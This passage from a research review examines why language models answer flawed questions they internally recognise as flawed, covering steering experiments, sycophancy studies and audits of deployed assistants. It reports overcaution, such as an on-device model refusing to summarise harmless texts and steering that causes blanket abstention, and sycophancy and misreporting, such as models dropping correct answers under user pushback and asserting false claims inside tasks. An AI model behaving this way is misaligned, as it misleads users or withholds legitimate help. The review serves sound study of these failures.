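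Mistral-7B was the only model that passed 30 points, the researchers' threshold for a strong effect, in all four tests. On maths, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B passed it only when the direction was subtracted, and Qwen3-14B missed it whether the direction was added or subtracted. The samples are small, so Mistral's 44 points on code amount to a difference of 12 replies out of 27.

Higher doses did not always work better, because they could make the replies incoherent. When Du and Hu added the direction to answerable maths questions in Mistral, the effect at the four doses was −2, 18, 33 and 0 points. At the highest dose, 92% of the replies collapsed into repetition or meaningless strings, which the researchers counted as failures. The other three models broke down at lower doses. At the third dose, 32% to 46% of their replies collapsed on average, compared with 10% of Mistral's. Random directions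 also damaged these models more than they damaged Mistral, so part of the difference between models comes from how much disturbance they tolerate.

Steering worked best on Mistral, which had the lowest AUROC on maths of the four steered models, at 0.909. The two Qwen models had the highest, at 0.988 and 0.992, so a clear signal did not guarantee a strong effect.

When steering worked, the models usually responded that a value was undefined or that the code would raise an error. They almost never gave a general refusal such as "I cannot answer". The direction therefore seems to encode something about invalidity, rather than simply making the model more likely to refuse.

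Neither of these tests repairs the original failure. Making a model object to answerable questions is over-refusal, and making it answer impossible ones creates more of the errors being studied. A repair would add the direction on impossible questions that the model had answered, and make it object to them instead. Du and Hu came closest to testing this in a broader comparison of 16 models, with replies scored by text patterns. At the best dose for each model, wrong answers to impossible questions fell by an average of 13 percentage points for maths, 9 for code, and 0.4 for questions about a passage that did not contain the answer. If failures came mainly from a signal that was slightly too weak, strengthening it should have fixed more of them.

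Passage questions gave weak results in the main experiment too. Adding a direction found on these questions made the four models wrongly object to answerable questions 4 to 24 points more often than adding a random direction did. The reverse test was impossible to run properly because no model had correctly objected to more than four of the unanswerable questions.

The labels add further uncertainty. Du and Hu used language models to help label the replies, and the first author checked only the uncertain cases. When they rechecked 37 apparent successes for Mistral on code, they overturned 10. They had also tightened the labelling rules since an earlier version of the analysis. For example, a reply that gave 20 as the result and then added an irrelevant remark about errors no longer counted as an objection. These changes reduced 17 of the 24 measured effects.

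### Directions that cause abstention on every question

Lavi and colleagues obtained much stronger effects on passage questions. They steered Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B along the directions they had used to detect unanswerable questions, with a prompt that allowed the reply "unanswerable". At the highest steering strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones, averaged across the datasets. Steering by the same amount in the opposite direction reduced these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%.

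This is good evidence that the direction influences abstention. Lavi and colleagues had chosen their directions for their effect on the reply, which may partly explain the contrast with Du and Hu's weak results. But at full strength the reply hardly depended on the question, just as adding 5 to x made the imaginary model object to everything. This kind of steering moves every question by the same amount along the direction, whereas a detector uses each question's position along it.

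Lim and colleagues found that one direction can produce abstention across several kinds of question. They found a separate direction for each of three kinds, namely questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and false premises, and extracted the component that the three directions had most in common. When they added this component, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B abstained on 78% to 100% of the answerable questions they had previously answered. On trivia questions, which were not used to find the component, the rate was 88% to 93%.

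All of these abstentions were mistakes, and some came with an invented reason. For example, when asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Qwen model replied that the question had a false premise because the two men never had children together. The correct answer is Cleopatra. Steering had made the model object to a question that had no flaw. A direction like this may control the form of the reply more than the judgement behind it, which would explain why it works across kinds of flaw when Kamiński and colleagues' probes did not. Lim and colleagues also found that changing how readily a model abstains can affect how it handles harmful requests, so the two behaviours are distinct but not independent.

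*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) studies steering on multiple-choice questions about social groups, where the right choice is "unknown" if the context is ambiguous. Steering along one direction changed the model's answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of the ambiguous questions, but also on 20.8% of those whose context gave the answer. On questions about religion with a clear answer, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. The bias score still improved because the model abstained indiscriminately, which made it look better than it was. A simple instruction to abstain produced a similar pattern without steering.

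The effect of changing a direction also depends on the examples used to find it. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two directions in Qwen3-4B, one from matched pairs of prompts and one from prompts with unrelated sources. The direction from matched pairs had consistently larger effects, while random directions had none. In models that also process images, *Dr. No* (2026) found that an abstention signal transferred unevenly between different reasons why a question is unanswerable.

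### Why a good probe may steer badly

Probing requires a direction along which the hidden states of sound and flawed questions overlap as little as possible, while steering requires one that moves a hidden state from where sound questions lie to where flawed ones lie.

Suppose the average sound question has the state (0, 0) and the average flawed one has (2, 1). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. The weights of the best linear probe are the difference between the averages, (2, 1), with each part divided by its variance. This gives (0.5, 4), so the probe depends almost entirely on the second number. Steering along (0.5, 4) would change the second number a great deal but would not change most of the difference in the first.

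Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a series of directions that ran from one close to the best probe to the plain difference between averages:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ, scaled to length 1

Here Δ is the difference between the averages, Σ describes how the states vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that allows for this variation, and a very large λ gives Δ. For a fair comparison, the strength of each direction was adjusted so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

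In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for probing was. This fits a result from Lavi and colleagues. On new datasets, their detection of unanswerable questions fell by an average of 30.2% with trained logistic-regression probes, but only 7.4% with differences between averages. If researchers reuse their best probe for steering and the experiment fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the property.

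Sadeghi and Becker also steered the three models towards "unknown" on 4,000 trivia questions, after sampling several answers to each question to measure consistency. When a model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample, steering raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points. When it gave the same wrong answer in at least four of five samples, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. The trivia questions were sound, but a model that answers a flawed question the same way every time, such as by returning 0 for the cotangent of −540°, might be just as hard to shift.

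Steering only the questions that a probe flags is one way to avoid needless abstention. In the same study, this protected correct answers, but it met the other requirement, keeping at least 80% of the added abstention on inconsistent wrong answers, only in Qwen.

### A near-perfect probe and few corrections

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report the most discouraging result about using internal signals to improve answers. They gave models 400 medical messages, of which 144 described a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), though a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982.

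The researchers then tried four ways of changing the models' internal states. They tried one of these on Steerling-8B, a model built around labelled concepts that users can adjust. The table shows the best result they report for each method.

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing labelled concepts | Steerling-8B | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
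| Strengthening 20 hazard-related features | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting states at layer 22 | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23 | Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected 26 missed hazards but lost 29 correct detections, so the hazard concepts seem to have contributed nothing. Steering at layer 23 did better, but reached its net gain of 15 detections only at the highest strength. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five and lost five, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven. At half strength, the chosen direction had a net gain of ten detections and the random direction had a net loss of six. The team ran out of computing time before it could test a random direction at the highest strength.

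Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its behaviour. They subtract the 45% detection rate from the AUROC of 98.2%, but the two measure different things. The detection rate is also too low, because the scoring software looked for certain keywords and missed advice phrased in other ways. A better version of the software raised the rate to 73%.

The probe's score may also partly reflect where the messages came from. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier given only each message's source would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. In line with this, the probe already scored 0.954 at layer 3, where the model has done little processing of the text.

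In the steering experiment, the researchers steered from the average state for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones, rather than along the direction this probe had found. The direction they used had a cosine of only 0.50 with the one separating hazardous from harmless messages. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers can compensate for a change made at a single layer. That could be true, but a poorly chosen direction would also leave most errors in place. The study is good evidence that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee an easy correction, but weaker evidence that internal changes cannot correct such errors at all.

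### How familiarity can switch off "can't answer"

If a model has a signal that favours objecting, a stronger signal that favours answering may cancel it. The best evidence for this comes from research on names that models do or do not recognise.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. The researchers asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, one feature was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones. The feature for unknown names responded, for example, to "Michael Joordan" and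 the film title "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before any training to admit ignorance, but the features also affected the chat model. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter version made the model decline almost every question about an unknown name, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature had the opposite effect and could lead the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also very large, about twice the length of the hidden state.

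The features also affected how the models recalled facts. In Gemma 2, later parts of the model normally use the hidden state at the end of a name to retrieve learned facts about it. The unknown-name feature weakened this connection even for famous names, and the known-name feature strengthened it. Yet when the researchers asked the smaller model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly. An internal sign that a name is unfamiliar therefore does not ensure that the model will say so when asked.

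*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024 that its developer, Anthropic, could inspect directly. The researchers built a simpler stand-in for the model with features that people could label, and traced which features influenced one another on a given prompt. They then tested the apparent connections by changing those features in Claude itself.

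Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that when researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could not find a record of him. The tracing pointed to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks Claude something. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activated features for familiar people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group and let Claude reply "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a sport for him, such as chess, apparently at random.

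The same suppression can happen without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, perhaps because Claude recognised Karpathy's name but did not know the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features recovered and Claude eventually declined to answer.

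This account is incomplete. Strengthening the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many other changes had to be very large to have an effect. The tracing method also gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

The "can't answer" features are also active when Claude questions a premise, so the mechanism could apply to flawed requests. Familiar terms such as quenching and tempering might suppress an objection to a false statement about them, even if the model represents the flaw. But the published examples of this mechanism all concern people's names, and small open models may not share Claude's default. Llama 3.1 8B answered three quarters of the unanswerable questions in the online SelfAware experiment.

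## Pressure from the user and from the task

The wording around a flaw can also push a model towards answering. Some of this pressure is social, as when the user states a false belief, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model goes along with it. Other pressure comes from the task. For example, a user might ask for a literature review passage, in LaTeX and formal prose, on the Tesla Model S "when it first launched in 2008". The car launched in 2012, but this user just wants the passage and is not defending the date or asking for agreement.

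### Sycophancy in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The assistants praised a poem or argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often dropped correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy, by up to 27% in Llama 2.

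Their last test used a false premise. The team chose 15 famous poems whose authors every assistant could name, credited each poem to other poets, and asked for an analysis. The assistants frequently analysed the poem as the wrong poet's work. One assistant correctly named John Donne as the author of "Song" when asked, but discussed it as Sylvia Plath's when the user said it was hers. This is a know-act gap because the assistants named the right poets in separate conversations.

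To look for a cause, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The team then fitted this model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in people's choices. If two replies differ only in one feature with a weight of 0.24, people choose the reply with more of it 56% of the time. No single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also tended to prefer more truthful replies.

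The same team examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with several possible replies. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually beat the agreeing reply, but lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts.

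Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers sampled up to 32 replies and kept the one it scored highest, the assistant accepted wrong answers and misattributed poems less often. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model accepted misattributed poems more often. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

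### Where sycophancy comes from in newer models

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that human preferences play a smaller part in sycophancy than many researchers had assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) distinguished appropriate from inappropriate agreement, since endorsing a true claim is not sycophantic. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

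These gaps were often largest where the user was right. The main exception was false claims about moral or personal matters in Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. For such claims, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These figures weaken the usual explanation but don't rule it out, because a model could still learn to agree too often from data that mostly rewards justified agreement.

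In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Testing the three models on three benchmarks gave nine comparisons. By the end of instruction tuning, each model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

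One of these benchmarks includes a measure of whether a model accepts the assumptions in a user's statement instead of challenging them, which is close to the problem of flawed requests. Acceptance was already common in the base models and changed little in most of them. This suggests that much of the tendency to accept a premise comes from learning to continue text. The study can't fully rule out preference training as a cause, though, because much of the instruction-tuning data came from other language models that had been through preference training.

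Information about the user can create social pressure even when the user doesn't argue. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### How a stated opinion reaches the answer

If a model agrees with a false statement, it may have recognised the error and agreed anyway, or the user's opinion may have stopped it from working out the right answer. Only the first case would be a know-act gap on that prompt.

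In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, each with about 7 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions the models could not answer without the opinion, so some of the agreement may come from ignorance. When the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, the rate changed by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Attributing the opinion to someone else ("they believe") instead of the user lowered the rate by an average of 13.6 points.

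The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. When the prompt contained no opinion, Llama-3.1-8B began to favour the correct answer around layers 16 to 19 of 32. When the prompt contained a wrong opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer. This fits the second account better than the first, despite the paper's title. But the logit lens only detects information in a form the model could output, so it could miss an earlier sign of the error.

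Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for such earlier signals in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly alone and incorrectly after hearing the user's opinion. They ran each question both ways, copied the hidden state at the last token from the plain run into the run with the opinion, and measured how far the original answer recovered:

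recovery = (Δpatched − Δopinion) / (Δplain − Δopinion)

Here Δ is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the user's answer. If Δ is 3 in the plain run, −2 with the opinion and 0 after the copying, recovery is 2/5, or 0.4. A recovery of 0 means the copied state made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the model's preference.

In Llama, recovery began to rise around layer 12. To find when the model selects an answer, the team also changed the correct letter by swapping the letters on two options, without stating any opinion. In that test, recovery was near zero until layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the end of the prompt several layers before the model selects its answer, and biases the selection.

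The researchers traced this early effect to a small set of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off a few of these heads in Llama removed most of the sycophancy and left accuracy on plain questions almost unchanged. In the other two models, the signal spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen, so the heads seem to carry the content of the opinion and not just a copied letter. Probes could read the user's answer from them easily but the correct answer only poorly.

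When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten most important heads were the same. Several of the others carried the model's original correct answer, and Chen, Ying and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. The right answer is present while the model abandons it, which is unsurprising because the model had just written it in the conversation. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also used probes to find heads that predict sycophancy, then steered along the probe directions.

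Pandey (2026) argues for the first account in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. Pandey ranked the attention heads in twelve open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, in two ways: by how differently they responded to wrong and correct user opinions, and by how differently they responded to true and false statements. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%.

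This is good evidence that the shared heads help the model resist a false opinion, but weaker evidence for the title's claim about the cases where the model agrees. The comparison averages over all prompts with a wrong opinion, and Gemma resisted most of those, so the signal could be strong when the model resists and weak or absent when it gives in. It is also odd that a model can judge statements equally well after losing the heads that supposedly signal that a statement is wrong. Chen, Ying and colleagues suggest that such heads reflect truthfulness, not the user's opinion. Both studies could be partly right if one set of heads carries the opinion, another carries some sign that it is false, and the answer depends on which has more influence.

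Models may also differ in how they represent sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemma-3-12B represents agreement on facts and agreement on opinions in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B does.

### False claims inside ordinary tasks

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied task pressure using 300 requests that each contain a false claim. Some claims get a detail wrong, such as a Tesla's launch date, and others are invented, such as a 2024 merger between OpenAI and Anthropic. The team gave eight models each request, first on its own and then inside a longer prompt that added background about the user, a format or length for the output, and an instruction that discouraged extra comments.

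Another language model judged the replies. It counted a reply as a correction if it pointed out the error, refused, or silently used the right information. The researchers use the term "correction suppression" for cases where a model corrects a claim presented alone but asserts it as fact inside a task. The suppression rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of claims the model corrected when they were presented alone.

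| Model | Corrected alone | Suppression rate, up to ten task prompts | Asserted the claim, single-prompt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 47.4% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |
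| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% | 4.3% |

The suppression rates are high partly because the researchers tried up to ten versions of the task prompt for each claim and recorded suppression if the model asserted the claim in any of them. A model with a 20% chance of failing on each of ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). GPT-5.1's 89.6% therefore doesn't mean that it let through nine in ten false claims on a typical prompt.

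The last column comes from a separate test of six of the models. The team combined all the added parts and reported the share of all 300 claims that each model asserted. GPT-5.1 asserted 30.0%, a third of its headline figure, and moved from the worst result to the fourth worst. The effect is still large for four of the models, because they asserted between 0.7% and 5.0% of the claims without the added text. The effect is only about 4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus.

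### Following instructions or suppressing a correction

Some task prompts contained direct requests for the behaviour that counts as a failure, such as "no disclaimers needed" and "don't explain the basics to me". Chen, Lin and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the prompt by adding one at a time. On average, the background raised the share of asserted claims by only 0.4 points, while a mild instruction against extra content raised it by 10.1. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, though it contained no instruction about corrections. All the parts together raised the share by 32.6 points.

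Stronger instructions had much larger effects. GPT-5.1 asserted 10.3% of the claims when given a 50-word limit and no instruction about comments. It asserted 61.0% when told there was no need to verify the basics, and 90.0% when told to state the claim as fact without caveats. The rate fell to 38.0% when the model was also told to ignore safety guidelines, perhaps because that phrase triggered its training against harmful requests.

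A model that obeys an instruction to leave out caveats is not necessarily hiding what it knows. If a claim has one wrong detail, the model could follow the instruction and still be accurate. For example, it could write the passage about the Tesla with the date 2012, and the judge would count that as a correction. With an invented merger, the model must either break the instruction or write fiction. In Qwen3.5-9B, suppression was most common for invented product versions (68.4%) and least common for achievements credited to the wrong person (28.2%). But it was also common for wrong dates (54.2%), which are easy to correct without comment. Instruction-following therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

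Length limits have an effect beyond leaving too little room for a correction. When every prompt included a mild instruction against extra content, Gemini 3 Flash asserted 29.3% of the claims under a 50-word limit, 39.5% under a 3,000-word limit and 14.7% with no limit. GPT-5.1 was less affected, at 18.3%, 11.7% and 11.3% respectively. For Gemini at least, a specified length seems to signal that the user wants a finished document.

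### Surprise and attention

Chen, Lin and colleagues argue that the model registers the error even when its answer doesn't mention it. They examined the 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were presented alone but asserted when they were part of a task. The hidden states over the words of each claim were almost identical in the two prompts, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer.

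The team also used perplexity to compare how unexpected those words were under the model. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each had been one of four equally likely options. The claim's perplexity on its own had a correlation of 0.96 with its perplexity in a task.

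The order of the prompt explains most of this. In the example prompts, the background comes before the claim, and the format and the instruction against comments come after it. A hidden state depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so without the background, the states over the claim would be identical with or without the later text, even in a model with no knowledge of Tesla. Only the background could change those states, and on its own it had almost no effect on behaviour.

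The study also did not compare false claims with true ones. A true sentence would probably have a similar perplexity in both prompts too, so the correlation cannot show that the model recognised a claim as false. Qwen corrected these errors when they appeared alone, which is better evidence that it recognises them.

The hidden states at the last token of the prompt, which has access to all the instructions, separated the isolated prompts from the task prompts most clearly at layers 11 to 23. The researchers take this as the point where the model commits to asserting the claim. But only the task prompts contained task instructions, so the separation may reflect the instructions themselves. A fairer test would compare task prompts that led to a correction with those that did not.

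The last measurement was of the final token's attention to the claim. In early layers, this attention was about 0.6 times as high in task prompts as in isolated ones, and in later layers it was 2 to 2.3 times as high. Chen, Lin and colleagues conclude from this that the task diverts the model's attention from the claim until the model has already decided to comply.

To account for prompt length, they divided the claim's average attention per token by the average over the whole prompt. The maximum score therefore depends on how much of the prompt the claim takes up. If the claim makes up 80% of an isolated prompt, its score cannot exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, even if it receives all the attention. If the same claim makes up 40% of a task prompt, the limit is 2.5. This difference alone could explain some of the increase in later layers. Lower attention in early layers is also unsurprising when the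 prompt contains other instructions.

### Two repairs without retraining

The first repair, Correction Direction Steering, steers along a difference between averages. The researchers wrote 30 new pairs of isolated and task prompts, and calculated

d = average of (h_alone − h_task), scaled to length 1

h′ = h + αd

where h is the hidden state at the last token. For Qwen3.5-9B, they added the direction at layer 11 with α = 10 each time the model produced a token.

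The second, Dynamic Payload Amplification, needs no example pairs. It first looks for the false claim by comparing how much attention each token receives from the last token in late and early layers:

Δᵢ = average late attention to token i − average early attention to token i

The method takes the longest stretch of tokens with a relatively high Δ, averages their hidden states at layer 31, and scales the result to length 1 to get a vector p. It then adds a multiple of p (70p for Qwen) to the state that produces the next token. This strengthens the influence of the prompt's content in that stretch.

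The table gives results on the 134 claims. General accuracy is measured on 233 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. DoLa is an earlier method that favours tokens whose scores rise between early and late layers.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: corrected | Qwen3.5-9B: general accuracy | Qwen3.5-9B: relative running time | Llama-3.1-8B: corrected | Llama-3.1-8B: general accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
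| None | 0% | 77.6% | 1.00 | 39.6% | 21.4% |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5% | 78.9% | 1.00 | 38.1% | 20.6% |
| DoLa | 34.3% | 75.9% | 2.26 | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| Correction Direction Steering | 58.2% | 61.0% | 1.00 | 53.7% | 34.0% |
| Dynamic Payload Amplification | 32.8% | 86.7% | 1.01 | 50.0% | 28.8% |

Steering corrected 78 of Qwen's 134 failures, far more than any other method. The 0% baseline exaggerates the gain, because the researchers had selected only claims that Qwen failed to correct, and almost any disturbance would correct a few. In a trial on 20 claims, steering in a random direction corrected 10%, compared with 50% for the chosen direction. Qwen's figures also include replies that only expressed doubt, whereas Llama's do not. On Llama, which had already corrected 39.6% of the claims, the differences between the better methods were within the margin of error.

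The main drawback of steering was that it lowered Qwen's general accuracy by almost 17 points. This may be because the researchers built the steering direction to point from prompts with task instructions towards prompts without them, so adding it could weaken the influence of instructions in general.

Amplification appeared to improve both models' scores on the general test, but this result is uncertain. The researchers excluded answers that reached the length limit, so a method that made a model run out of space on hard questions would raise its score without improving its answers. With 233 questions, the margin of error is also about 5 points. Amplification corrected 43.0% of wrong details and 14.5% of invented events.

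Neither repair was tested on sound requests that contained only true claims, which matters because similar steering by Lavi and colleagues led to abstention on nearly all answerable questions. In one example, the steered model firmly denied that Elon Musk had given a certain lecture at Tsinghua University in 2026. The researchers had invented the lecture, so the denial was right. But a model cannot know about events after its training, so it might have denied a real lecture just as firmly.

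### Misleading letters about medicines

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar failure in medicine. They asked models to write a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. The request makes no sense because both names refer to the same drug, as with Tylenol and acetaminophen. The group's earlier work had shown that the models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly.

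GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47. Llama 3 70B rejected the request most often, but in fewer than half of the cases. The researchers call this sycophancy, but it looks more like task pressure, since the false claim is part of the assignment and the user never asks the model to agree with an opinion.

The evidence of recognition is also indirect, because matching the brand and generic names shows that a model has the fact it needs, but not that it has noticed the conflict with the request. The request isn't quite impossible either, since brand and generic products can differ in their inactive ingredients, and a manufacturer may recall one and not the other. A careful reply would include a question about what the warning was based on.

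Changes to the prompt helped the larger models most. When the prompt said that the model could reject the request, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32, while the Llama models hardly changed. When the prompt also told the model to recall how the brand and generic names matched, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each rejected 47 requests and gave the right reason. Llama 3 70B rejected 46 and GPT-4o mini rejected 31. Llama 3 8B also refused much more often, but 33 of its refusals didn't explain the flaw. Because the instruction about names identifies the flaw, a user would already have to know what was wrong with the request to write it.

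Chen, Gao and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B to reject such requests without a hint. Their 300 training examples paired the original requests with good replies that larger models had written when given both hints. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and 79% of its replies gave the right reason. Llama's rate rose from 30% to 99%, and 70% of its replies gave the right reason. The training also helped with other pairs of names for the same thing, such as writers' real names and pseudonyms.

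The models' scores on ten general benchmarks barely changed after retraining. The team also tested the models on 20 sound requests, half of them based on real drug recalls. The retrained GPT-4o mini refused five of these and Llama refused eight, so part of the improvement came from a greater readiness to refuse. The researchers still describe the results as a good balance because the models explained their refusals.

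## Tests of deployed assistants

A company that turns a language model into a product adds standing instructions, an output format and safety filters, each of which can change how the product handles a flawed request. Testing the product measures their combined effect, but outside testers can normally see only the replies.

### A model built into Apple devices

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) audits the language model of about 3 billion parameters that comes with Apple devices. Outside developers can build this model into their apps. It runs on the device, typically with no server checking its output.

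The model received 110 questions with a false premise, such as those about a property of something that does not exist, and 150 sound ones. It declined to answer or challenged the premise in 34 of the 110 cases, and confidently invented an answer in the other 76 (69.1%). It declined only one of the sound questions (0.7%), so its objections were rare but almost always justified. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, abstained about equally often on answerable and unanswerable questions in the online SelfAware experiment.

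The table compares Apple's model with three open-weight models of similar size. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Confident invention: false-premise questions | Confident wrong answer: ordinary factual questions | Refusal: harmless texts to summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on-device model | 69.1 | 67.9 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.4 | 66.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7 | 35.7 | 0.0 |
| Ministral-3B | 7.3 | 54.3 | 0.0 |

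An invented answer counted only if the model rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. Apple's model rated its confidence at about 99 almost every time, so all its invented answers counted, but an invented answer that a model rated at 70 would not have. The threshold may therefore understate how often Llama and Ministral invented answers. It does not explain Gemma's lower rate well, because Gemma gave confident wrong answers to ordinary questions about as often as Apple's model did.

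The output format may explain more of the difference between Apple's model and the others. Apple's software made the model fill in a fixed structure, which suppresses written reasoning and may leave little room for an objection, while the other models replied through an ordinary online service. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge they could not control for format. Their scoring software also detected objections by matching set phrases, so it could have missed objections worded differently.

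Apple's model refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless emails, news articles and technical posts. Apple's more permissive safety setting changed the outcome for only one text. These needless refusals may have a different cause from the invented answers, although the audit describes both as a single fault that goes in opposite directions. Summarising a text doesn't involve answering an impossible question, so the refusals look more like misplaced caution about harmful content. Du and Hu found that the directions for harmful requests and impossible questions barely overlap in other models, and a product could easily be too cautious about one and not cautious enough about the other.

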